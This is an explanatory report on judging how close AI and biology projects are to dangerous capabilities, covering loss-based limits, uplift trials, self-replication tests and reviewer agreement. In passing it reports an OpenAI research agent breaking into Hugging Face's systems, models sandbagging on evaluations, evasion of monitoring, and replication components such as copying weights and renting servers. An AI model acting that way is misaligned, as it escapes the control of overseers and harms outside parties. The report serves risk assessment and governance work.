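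On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may exceed human ability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind. They did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

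Perplexity is useful to reviewers because it is available earlier than the usual tests. Developers can measure it during pretraining and, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), use it to forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. Reviewers and developers could therefore agree on a perplexity condition before a project starts.

### What perplexity misses

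Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure in that article on 4 December and published his own company's curve in return. But he identified three drawbacks in using loss as a limit, beginning with its blindness to reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, sets out his figures for four OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests:

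| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models are almost identical on Pachocki's measure but 22 points apart in ability. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also scored 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

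Kaplan also thinks a loss limit would be easy to evade. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) summarises his argument that a developer could, at almost no cost, adjust its training so that the reported loss got worse while the model stayed just as strong. A cap on pretraining alone would also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

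Kaplan has an interest in the outcome, as Pachocki does, but his main point doesn't depend on Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. By this measure, nearly all the company's progress in that period came from outside pretraining. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already warned in January 2025 that governments were basing their laws on the scale of pretraining just as companies turned to other methods.

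Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. As an invented example, suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If one company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 170, the first model scores 0.90, while the second scores 0.69 and appears to have entered Pachocki's window. Developers could easily fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters and using the same test text, but they would then have to keep that text out of everyone's training data.

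### One number as a distance rating

Even a perfectly comparable score would only rank models. To tell how far a model is from danger, somebody would also have to know where on the scale each dangerous ability appears. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would fall where on the scale, and Pachocki's uncertainty about his own window supports this. The point also differs between abilities. A model might be able to help a novice with a biological weapon at one score but replicate itself only at a much lower one, so a single limit would be too strict for one danger or too loose for the other.

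Other general measures don't solve this. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. If he is right, the 12 points between GPT-4.5 and o3 on Kaplan's preferred index show which model did better on the tests, but can't be compared with 12 points elsewhere on the index. Computing power doesn't solve the problem either. Kaplan repeats a colleague's disclosure that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, well below outsiders' estimates.

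Predictions about particular tasks may be more useful than any general score. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) modelled test results directly from the amount of compute used in training in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. A simple formula fit the results well on several common tests, provided that the amount of training text grew in proportion to the size of the model. A developer might be able to use the same method to forecast how far a model is from performing one component task of a dangerous ability, although ordinary benchmarks are easier to predict than an attack that requires many steps.

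Loss could still be useful as an alarm. Kaplan describes it as giving a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. A model whose loss fell below an agreed level would therefore almost certainly be capable, and a review at that point would seldom be wasted. A loss above that level would prove very little about safety, because reinforcement learning could make up the difference in capability. Used alone, loss would produce few false alarms but miss many hazards, which is the wrong balance when the end capability is severe.

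Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working at the companies would check the figures. His measures overlap with those in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A model that was only moderately capable but good at evading monitors would pass a loss limit but fail Kaplan's tests. The drawback is that companies would have to agree on several limits instead of one, and on what to do when the measures conflict.

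### The EU's exemption for research

European law takes nearly the opposite approach from Article VIII. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. It also exempts systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. The assumption is that research is remote from harm, which is true of most products. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, can't discriminate against anyone until an employer uses it.

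An agent that can break out of a test can affect outsiders before any customer uses it, as happened to Hugging Face in July. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that some lawyers believed the exemption put such tests outside the Act. The text gives them some support, because OpenAI's model was unreleased and still being evaluated. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had intended to keep its agents inside one.

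There is a reasonable case that the Act does not exempt everything before a model's release. It requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. That duty would have little effect if all work before release were exempt. OpenAI maintains a separate governance framework for the models the Act covers. A defender of the exemption could answer that the duty concerns models a company puts on the market, not research models that nobody sells.

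The exemption doesn't excuse breaking into computers, since exempt research must still comply with other EU law. The dispute is over whether the Commission can use the AI Act to examine how a company contained its agents. The simplest rule would be to end a test's exemption once an agent acts on somebody else's systems. Investigators can establish that from network records, but would struggle to prove how close a research model was to a dangerous capability.

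## Three end capabilities taken apart: autonomous weapons, help with bioweapons, self-replicating AI

To judge how close a project is to a dangerous capability, a rater has to decide what would count as having it, split it into component tasks, and check which of those somebody can already perform. Engineers can buy most parts of a weapon that picks its own targets. An amateur making a virus with a chatbot's help still needs laboratory skills, which are slow and expensive to test. AI systems can already do much of what copying themselves requires, at least in simulations.

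### Autonomous weapons

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported. The department revised the directive in 2023 but kept this definition, Human Rights Watch (2023) notes. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, and people routinely confuse "autonomous weapons" with narrower terms such as "semi-autonomous weapons systems", according to an article in Just Security.

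Under the directive, a weapon counts as autonomous if it can attack without a person intervening, however simple or advanced it is. A crude device that fired at anything moving would qualify. In this broad sense the capability already exists. The Phalanx, a gun mounted on warships, can find, track and fire at incoming missiles automatically. A reviewer therefore has to name something narrower, such as a small drone that can find and attack particular vehicles in a town, without human approval, while an enemy jams its signals.

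Such a drone would have to:

- reach an area and move around in it
- detect objects and recognise what they are
- choose which of them to attack
- carry a weapon and release it
- coordinate with other drones, if several work together

Most of the components of an autonomous weapon are already mature civilian technology. Survey drones follow routes and avoid obstacles, ordinary cameras recognise cars and people, and light-show companies fly hundreds of drones in formation.

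Suppose a funder receives three civilian proposals. One team wants a forestry drone to fly beneath trees without satellite navigation, another wants a rescue drone to recognise people in rubble, and a third wants fifty drones to share the mapping of a wildfire. Each result could go into an armed drone with little change, so all three are close to an autonomous weapon if we count only the modification needed. But an arms manufacturer could already buy something similar to the rescue and wildfire systems, and improving a component that already works adds little to the chance that the whole weapon works, as we saw with the four-component model. The forestry drone is harder to place because many civilian drones can't fly without satellite navigation, and an enemy couldn't stop one that can by jamming the satellite signal.

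The remaining work is mostly integration and authorisation. Integration means joining the recognition software to a weapon and making the combination work in battle. The Department of Defense requires such a weapon to have shown that it performs reliably "under realistic conditions", and attempts to deceive the machine are hard to reproduce in a test. A project that connected an old navigation system and an old recogniser to a weapon could therefore be much nearer to the end capability than any of the three civilian proposals, even if it produced nothing worth publishing.

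Authorising an autonomous weapon is a decision that can take an afternoon. According to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a "human in the loop". A departmental proposal to develop one must pass a demanding review by senior officials or qualify for an exemption. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a person has selected, may need only a software change to become autonomous. The last step may therefore involve no research, so no funder would be asked about it.

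The policy also takes effect late in a project. The 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* ("Autonomy in weapon systems") expressly excluded "unarmed, unmanned platforms", so a drone that could follow one person through a crowd was outside the policy until somebody armed it. The current version covers weapons from design to use, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. But it applies only inside the department, and Human Rights Watch points out that it does not bind the CIA, which has used armed drones.

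Rating all navigation, recognition and coordination research as near to autonomous weapons would raise a false alarm for most of robotics, even though the rating would be true by some measures. Civilian funders would do better to look for the few features that civilian users seldom need, such as resistance to deliberate deception or software that ranks people as targets. They could also check whether a design that includes human approval makes that step difficult to remove.

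### What counts as help with a bioweapon

Many chatbots can explain how viruses work, but so can library books. Evaluators therefore measure uplift, which is how much a tool improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. The result depends on who the person is and what they would use without the tool.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives one of the clearest accounts of what would count as dangerous help with bioweapons. The report covers only attacks in which an individual or very small group engineers a virus and causes an epidemic. Righetti identifies three barriers that now make such an attack very unlikely. The attacker would have to know of a suitable virus, have the laboratory skill to make it, and plan and carry out the attack without being stopped. An AI system could lower each barrier separately, so Righetti proposes a threshold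 for each. The laboratory threshold is met if, in a randomised trial, AI enables an additional 10 per cent of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics to make a virus as complex as influenza. The planning threshold is met if a panel of experts judges the AI-assisted plans satisfactory.

Righetti then converts such test results into a risk. For each of three groups, the model uses the number of people (*A*), the share who could make a virus in a laboratory (*L*), the share who would be caught or stopped (*O*) and the share who would try in a given year (*R*). *E* is the chance that an attack grows into an epidemic. The yearly chance of an epidemic is then roughly

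*A* × *L* × (1 − *O*) × *R* × *E*, added up over the three groups.

Multiplying this by the deaths such an epidemic might cause gives the expected deaths per year. Righetti's central estimates of who could make a virus are:

| Group | People | Able without AI help | Able if the AI thresholds are crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | about 150,000 | 20% | 40% |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | about 20 million | 1% | 11% |
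| Others | about 200 million | 0.1% | 1% |

If AI systems crossed the thresholds for laboratory skill and planning, and nobody added safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 a year to 14,000. Righetti values the difference at about $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. (The published figures come from simulations over ranges, so multiplying the central estimates does not reproduce them exactly.)

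The table shows why most evaluators test novices. If one more person in every hundred learned the skill, there would be 1,500 more capable biologists and 200,000 more capable graduates. Righetti thinks a biologist is ten times as likely to try as a graduate, but the graduates would still add about 13 times as much risk, before accounting for how likely each group is to get caught.

The model's result also depends heavily on things that no test of an AI system can measure. Righetti assumes that AI help would double the share of people in the two less expert groups who try. On the central estimates, leaving that share unchanged would remove somewhat under half of the risk in the AI scenario. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) reviewed the model and gave a lower median estimate, a rise from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Righetti's own 90 per cent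 range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15 to about 13 per cent, far wider than the seven-fold effect the model was built to estimate. A committee would therefore be wrong to treat 1.0 per cent as a measurement.

 A committee can use the model more safely to see which assumption divides its members, or which of two projects would affect more people.

### What the uplift trials found

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, including Righetti, tested the laboratory barrier directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models of mid-2025 with the safety filters off. For eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on a series of tasks that together resemble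 making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

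With so few completions, the trial could easily have missed a large effect. If AI help had doubled the completion rate, we would expect about ten completions against five, which is not a statistically significant difference in groups of this size. Still, a rough calculation from the same figures suggests that AI help is unlikely to have raised the completion rate by more than about seven percentage points, so those models probably fell short of the ten points that Righetti's test requires. The trial differed from that test, though, because not all participants were science graduates and the virus was not influenza.

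Tests on a computer had suggested something much more alarming. According to METR (2026), by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI help raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5 per cent to over 17. The exception was a long virology task for which both groups received the key scientific paper. Novices without AI scored 0.58 and those with it 0.53, which the researchers do not consider a real difference. They suspect that participants only had to read the paper they were given, rather than search for the right source. If so, part of the uplift on such tests comes from help with finding literature, and a published paper can also give novices that help.

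Researchers disagree about why good test scores did not carry over to the laboratory. Many people point to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes only with experience. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviews the participants' conversations with the models and finds that the models often gave wrong advice. It also reports that 2026 models recommend the right materials where the earlier ones recommended the wrong ones. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that lack of experience is a weak safeguard.

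The distance rating depends on which explanation is right. If poor manual skill was the main obstacle, better models would help little and the distance would shrink slowly, but if bad advice was a large part of it, each new model shortens the distance and a rating based on a trial of mid-2025 models is already out of date. The conversations support the second explanation at least in part, since Hong and colleagues also found that the models frequently suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Repeating the trial with current models would show how much of the barrier is left.

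The largest recent study tested planning instead. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with only a search engine and some with an unreleased AI model. One group wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help, so the researchers could separate how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch from how much it helped them improve one. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had AI help.

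The researchers, led by a team at Amazon, decided beforehand to count uplift as "material" only if the improvement was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10 per cent of the scoring scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met these conditions. Biology showed the least uplift of the four. The developer then changed the model's training and filters, and in a second test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

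Such strict rules make false alarms rare but missed hazards more likely, especially with only 35 to 49 people in each group. A verdict of "no material uplift" in biology therefore means the study did not find a large and consistent effect. Another of the study's criteria was too lenient to show a reviewer which field is nearest to danger. It required at least 10 per cent of the model-assisted plans to earn an expert-level rating for instruction, and every field passed, from 19 per cent in biology to 69 per cent in chemistry.

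The choice of comparison can also make a model look far from a dangerous capability. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam, the company's new model, or Kimi K3, a rival's model. The trial had no laboratory component, and its result was not statistically significant. This comparison is a sensible way to estimate what releasing Beam would add. But if every developer compares its model with the best one already available, each may find only a small increase in capability, even though the increases accumulate across releases.

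### Placing biological AI projects

Evaluators have limited time, and it makes sense to spend most of it on capabilities that could lead to large-scale harm, above all outbreaks of transmissible disease. The risk comes from specialised biological tools as well as chatbots. These tools are AI models for jobs such as designing proteins or predicting how a virus will mutate, and they can make experts more capable rather than making novices competent. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* follows an earlier index that placed 13 of 57 leading tools in its "Red" class.

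RAND's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026) covers the use of AI to modify selected properties of viruses and combines the impact of a change with the ability of the person attempting it. How a reviewer combines two such scores can determine which project looks worse. In an invented example, one project scores 5 for impact and 1 for the range of people able to use it, and another scores 2 and 4. Adding the scores gives 6 for both projects, while multiplying them gives 5 and 8, which makes the second look worse. A reviewer who looked only at impact would rate the first as worse.

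An AI assistant that helps students find out why their cells are dying raises basic skill across a very large group, which is the quantity Righetti's model is most sensitive to. A tool that predicts how a virus might escape immunity helps few people but could make the worst outcome worse. A project that lets a general AI agent operate specialised tools combines both effects, yet it may look like routine software integration to a committee of biologists.

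That combination already partly exists. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents can manage the first steps of using such tools, which could reduce the expertise needed to use them. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three computer-based tasks, some dual-use, that require both biology and programming. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In laboratory checks, a robot following one model's instructions assembled DNA correctly, which suggests that automation could replace some of the manual skill that Hong's novices lacked.

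A developer may try to keep its distance rating low by withholding a tool and publishing only a description. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes an evaluation of whether agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. As agents get better at this, reviewers should increasingly treat a detailed paper about a tool as a release of the tool.

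### An AI system that copies itself

An AI system could replicate autonomously if it could obtain resources, get hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), copy them to other computers and keep running there, all without human help. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published RepliBench, which divides these four abilities into 20 evaluations with 86 tasks.

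According to *RepliBench*, the five leading models tested did not pose a credible threat of replicating themselves, but they succeeded at many components and were improving rapidly. They could rent computers from cloud providers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that some companies require and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Obtaining the weights of a model that anybody can download takes no skill, so for such a model one of the four abilities is already met.

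The AI Security Institute later reported that success rates on its self-replication evaluations had risen from 5 per cent to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025. An average over tasks is a poor guide to whether a model can complete the whole sequence, so this doesn't mean models are 60 per cent of the way to self-replication. Suppose a model succeeds 95 per cent of the time at three of the four abilities and 5 per cent of the time at the fourth. Its average is 72.5 per cent, but if the abilities are independent, its chance of managing all four is 0.95³ × 0.05, or about 4 per cent. A model that scored 60 per cent on each would have a lower average but a higher chance of managing all four, about 13 per cent.

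Even a 4 per cent chance of success would not be reassuring if a company ran the model many times, because a hundred independent attempts would have about a 98 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, since an identity check that stops one copy will probably stop the next for the same reason. But one person willing to lend their name could get all the copies past that check. This would no longer be replication without human help, though it might be just as hard to stop.

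Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) give the most systematic criticism of such tests in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Three of them separately judged whether each study they reviewed measured the intended ability, covered all of it, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. Only two studies dealt with autonomous replication. One gave weak evidence for it and the other weak evidence against it, so the team rated the evidence "speculative".

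That word describes the evidence rather than the distance from the capability. Uuk and colleagues stress that the studies cover systems available up to mid-2025, at least a generation behind the current ones, and that artificial tests may understate real risk. They also say any study is limited because nobody can responsibly let a model loose to find out whether it survives. The AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, so a poor score is weaker evidence of distance if the model might have had a reason to fail.

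Incidents supply some of the missing evidence. In July 2026, an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face's systems, which were real computers with real defences. Paying for servers and keeping a copy running for months would take much more than breaking in, but the incident makes it harder to argue that models show these abilities only in tests.

Persistence seems to be the component for funders to watch. An agent that rents and configures cloud servers repeats something models could already do in 2025. Persistence was one of the two weaknesses that RepliBench found, and an agent that works for weeks, notices its own faults and recovers from them addresses it. Many customers also want to buy such an agent. A project to make identity checks harder for AI agents to pass would increase the distance to self-replicating AI.

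### Capability thresholds and early warnings

AI developers use these component tests to decide when a model needs extra safeguards. They set capability thresholds in advance, which are the levels of ability that require those safeguards. Gupta and colleagues list frameworks of this kind at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and note that the companies define and test their thresholds in substantially different ways. A model's distance from danger is then the gap between its test results and the threshold.

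A developer that waited until a model reached the threshold would be too late, because models improve between tests and safeguards take time to build. Google DeepMind's framework therefore uses early-warning evaluations, with an alert level below the threshold itself. The sum behind such a level is simple:

alert level = threshold − (improvement per month × months until the next test and new safeguards are ready)

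The self-replication results rose 55 points in about two years, or roughly 2.3 points a month. If a developer set its threshold at 80 per cent (a figure invented for illustration), tested every six months and needed three more months to add safeguards, the alert level would be 80 − 2.3 × 9, or about 59 per cent. The 2025 result of 60 per cent would already have triggered an alert. Progress seldom follows a straight line, so a cautious developer would add a margin for jumps and test errors.

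The evidence is often too weak to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model had passed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. Under that approach the developer has to show that a model is far from the dangerous capability, whereas the rules Gupta and colleagues used required evidence that it was near. An inconclusive trial would therefore lead to safeguards only under Anthropic's approach.

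Adding safeguards in doubtful cases means that filters also block questions from biologists with legitimate work. It is still the better default for a danger as severe as an epidemic, provided that the developer can lift the safeguards later. Cheap computer tests suit the decision to add safeguards because they give results quickly, even if those results overstate the danger. Laboratory trials are slower and suit the later decision about whether to lift them. Hong's participants finished in August 2025, but the results did not appear until February 2026, when developers already had newer models.

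### What "near" means in each case

| | Autonomous weapon | Help with a bioweapon | Autonomous replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as having it | A weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention | AI enables many more people to make a dangerous virus and plan its use | An AI system obtains resources, copies itself and keeps running without human help |
| Components largely met | Navigation, recognition and coordination, all in civilian products | Finding literature and, increasingly, giving correct advice | Renting computers, writing programs that spread, copying poorly protected weights |
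| What mostly remains | Integration, testing against an enemy, and authorisation | Laboratory work by people with little experience | Identity checks and reliable long-term operation |
| Best available evidence | The design, and whether a person must approve each attack | Randomised trials, preferably in a laboratory | Component tests in simulation, and incidents |
| What "near" means | Somebody could join existing parts and decide to use them | A measurable rise in how many people could succeed | No single component still fails almost every time |
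| How a rating is likely to go wrong | Civilian research looks near, and the final decision escapes review | The trial tested older models or was too small | A good average hides one weak component, or a helper removes it |

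## Whether reviewers, human and machine, give the same rating

A distance rating helps a funder only if it depends more on the project than on the reviewer. Researchers check this by measuring inter-rater agreement, the extent to which reviewers working separately give the same project the same rating. Low agreement means that some of the ratings must be wrong and that an applicant's chances depend partly on which reviewers rate the project, though high agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are right.

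### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is the share of projects that two reviewers rate alike. It makes reviewers look better than they are, because two people who rated at random would also agree on some projects. Suppose two reviewers each rate the same 100 projects as near to a dangerous capability or distant from it:

| | Second reviewer: near | Second reviewer: distant |
|---|---|---|
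| First reviewer: near | 15 | 10 |
| First reviewer: distant | 10 | 65 |

They agree on 80 projects. But each of them called 25 projects near and 75 distant. If they had handed out those ratings at random, they would have agreed on 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 62.5 per cent of the projects anyway. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

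kappa = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Correcting for chance matters most when hazards are rare. Suppose each reviewer calls three of the 100 projects near, and only one project is on both lists. They agree on 96 projects, but chance alone would give 94.2 per cent agreement, so kappa is only 0.31. Some statisticians think kappa understates agreement in such cases, because it falls whenever one answer is much more common than the other. A committee would probably learn more from being told that the reviewers agreed on one of the five projects that either of them called near.

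For scales with several grades, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha. It works like kappa but can compare more than two raters, and it can treat ratings of 1 and 5 as a worse disagreement than ratings of 2 and 3.

### Experts and students on four real projects

*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* offers some of the most direct evidence on how far reviewers of dual-use research agree. Between July and November 2021, 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students each assessed up to four projects from the iGEM competition. Each project was rated by 8 to 11 experts. The researchers labelled the projects "insect vectors", "non-canonical amino acids" (non-standard protein building blocks), "immune escape" and "psilocybin" (a hallucinogen). The form's guided questions came from 2014 US guidance.

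On two of the four projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five grades. Their ratings varied at least as much as the students' did. The researchers had expected experts to agree more because they would draw on shared knowledge. With so few experts, the study could have missed a modest advantage in consistency, but probably not a large one. Experts disagreed even more about their field as a whole. Their estimates of the share of current synthetic biology research with potential for serious misuse ranged from 3 to 100 per cent and averaged 46 per cent, almost the same as the students' 48.

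Two randomly chosen experts who had rated the same project agreed on about 60 per cent of the eight possible safeguards. This figure is not corrected for chance. The experts endorsed an average of 2.43 safeguards per project, or about 30 per cent of the list, and two people who each endorsed 30 per cent at random would agree 0.3² + 0.7² = 58 per cent of the time. With all projects and safeguards pooled, the experts therefore agreed barely more often than chance, with a rough kappa of 0.05.

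Experts agreed more often about whether a team should modify or stop its project (81 per cent) than about milder measures such as extra training (53 per cent). But few experts wanted a project modified or stopped, and two people who each chose this at random one time in ten would agree 82 per cent of the time.

The researchers simplified these answers, which may have made agreement look higher or lower than it was. They counted "seriously consider" as an endorsement and "the team could consider it" as a rejection, so two experts with nearly the same opinion could appear to disagree. But an expert who would seriously consider a safeguard counted as agreeing with one who would halt the project without it.

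Students rated each project twice, once after reading about it and again after answering the guided questions. Their average ratings hardly changed. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes a more thorough form will improve reviewers' judgement, although the average could have stayed the same because some students raised their ratings while others lowered theirs. The experts gave only one rating, after answering the questions, so the study can't show whether the form affected them.

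Some of the disagreement may have come from different readings of the question. Students gave the psilocybin project an average risk of 3.5, while experts gave it 1.8. The researchers suspect that the two groups had different ideas about whether making an illegal drug counts as the kind of misuse they were rating. One sentence in the instructions could clarify this, and a reviewer who had to name the end capability would have noticed the ambiguity immediately.

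Experts also rated the projects as less risky overall, by about 0.6 of a grade, and as somewhat less beneficial. They may have seen promising projects fail more often and so expected less from these. If that is the reason, giving reviewers the usual success rate for similar projects would remove one source of disagreement.

### What a committee of five can miss

A committee can combine knowledge that no single member has, but it considers only the objections that somebody raises. Two of the eight experts who judged the insect project would have stopped it. If experts in general hold that view in the same proportion, the chance that a randomly chosen committee of five, the US minimum, includes none of them is

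(1 − 2/8)⁵ = 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.24.

One expert in eight would have stopped the psilocybin project, so the chance that five reviewers would all approve it is (1 − 1/8)⁵, or about 51 per cent. Discussion may not help a committee that starts out unanimous, since people who already agree tend to become more confident when they talk to one another. Institutions have reported informally that their committees approve nearly everything.

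The same figures show how differently institutions might treat identical work. If every committee of five decided by simple majority and nobody changed their mind, about one in ten would stop the insect project. A committee would need 11 members to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one person who wanted to stop it.

These calculations rest on the judgements of only eight experts, two of whom would stop the project. The true share of experts who would stop it could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent, so the chance of a committee without a dissenter could be anywhere from 85 per cent to less than 1 per cent. Nobody knows whether the two experts were right.

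Real committees probably agree more than these individuals did. Committee members can talk to each other and ask the applicant questions, whereas several participants complained that they lacked the information to judge. The projects were also borderline by design, because the competition bans work with the most dangerous pathogens and the researchers chose projects that had raised some concern. Reviewers would presumably agree about clear cases such as a yoghurt culture or a more transmissible smallpox virus. The data are from 2021, before the US rules of 2024 and 2026, although the 2024 guidance reused much of the earlier text on assessing risk.

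The researchers make several suggestions for committees. The easiest is for members to write down their judgements privately and share them all before the discussion starts, so that a confident or senior colleague can't set the tone. This would also let an institution measure how much its reviewers agree without extra work. The researchers also suggest that reviewers describe the harm they fear and how it would come about, instead of giving only a score, because two reviewers who both write "3" may be worried about entirely different things.

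Better information won't resolve disagreements about how much risk is acceptable. The researchers suggest borrowing from US nuclear regulation, which sets a level of risk so low that almost everyone would accept it. They concede that the misuse of research is much harder to model than a reactor accident. Making safeguards cheaper may be more practical, because reviewers who disagree about a danger can still agree to a precaution that costs little.

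### One definition and two lists at NIH

In 2025, two groups of NIH officials screened the same research under the same definition and reached different results. An executive order of 5 May had told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which it defined by nearly the same seven outcomes as the policy of July 2026. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), dated 18 June, gave grant holders until the end of the month to report any of their projects that the agency had missed. NIH would suspend projects that met the definition, at least until the new policy took effect, and would accept no requests for exceptions.

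Staff at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, drew up a list of possible cases and then shortened it. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list. Treatment Action Group (2025), a tuberculosis and HIV research and advocacy organisation, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among the more than 40 that NIH suspended. Citing the Washington Post, it said that Memoli had put nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies back on the list, though NIH's own reviewers considered them safe. It also cited a letter, obtained by the journal Science, in which Memoli named 172 further awards that NIH might suspend.

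NIH defended the decision in a post on X, which OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces. According to the post, the director's office had asked for every project that "could potentially fall under" the definition, but staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones really did, when the final decision was supposed to follow the new policy. By this account, the pause was temporary and Memoli was only restoring the list his office had requested.

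The argument for distrusting the staff's judgement predates this dispute. Reason (2025) argued that an earlier federal panel had reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all of them go ahead unchanged, while funding agencies decided which experiments would face the tougher review. An official who removes projects from a list of possible hazards uses the same discretion that critics want to take away from funders. The panel's approval rate is weak evidence by itself, though, because nearly all the experiments it reviewed may have been sound.

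Treatment Action Group objected that most of the suspended tuberculosis studies used common techniques to find out how the bacterium resists drugs or evades the immune system. NIH had listed twelve of them under the outcome that covers resistance to treatment. The group said the studies investigated resistance that already exists in nature, and that some were meant to weaken the bacterium. ASM (2025), writing to NIH's director on behalf of 40 organisations, said the stopped work included experiments that tuberculosis researchers had done safely for more than 40 years. It also mentioned reports that agencies and their staff disagreed about how to interpret the order.

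The two lists differed in large part because the groups were answering different questions. The staff tried to decide whether a project was dangerous gain-of-function research, while the leadership wanted to know whether it might be. Both questions are reasonable, but the second produces a longer list. NIH's public notice, however, announced the suspension of projects "meeting the definition", which is much closer to the staff's question.

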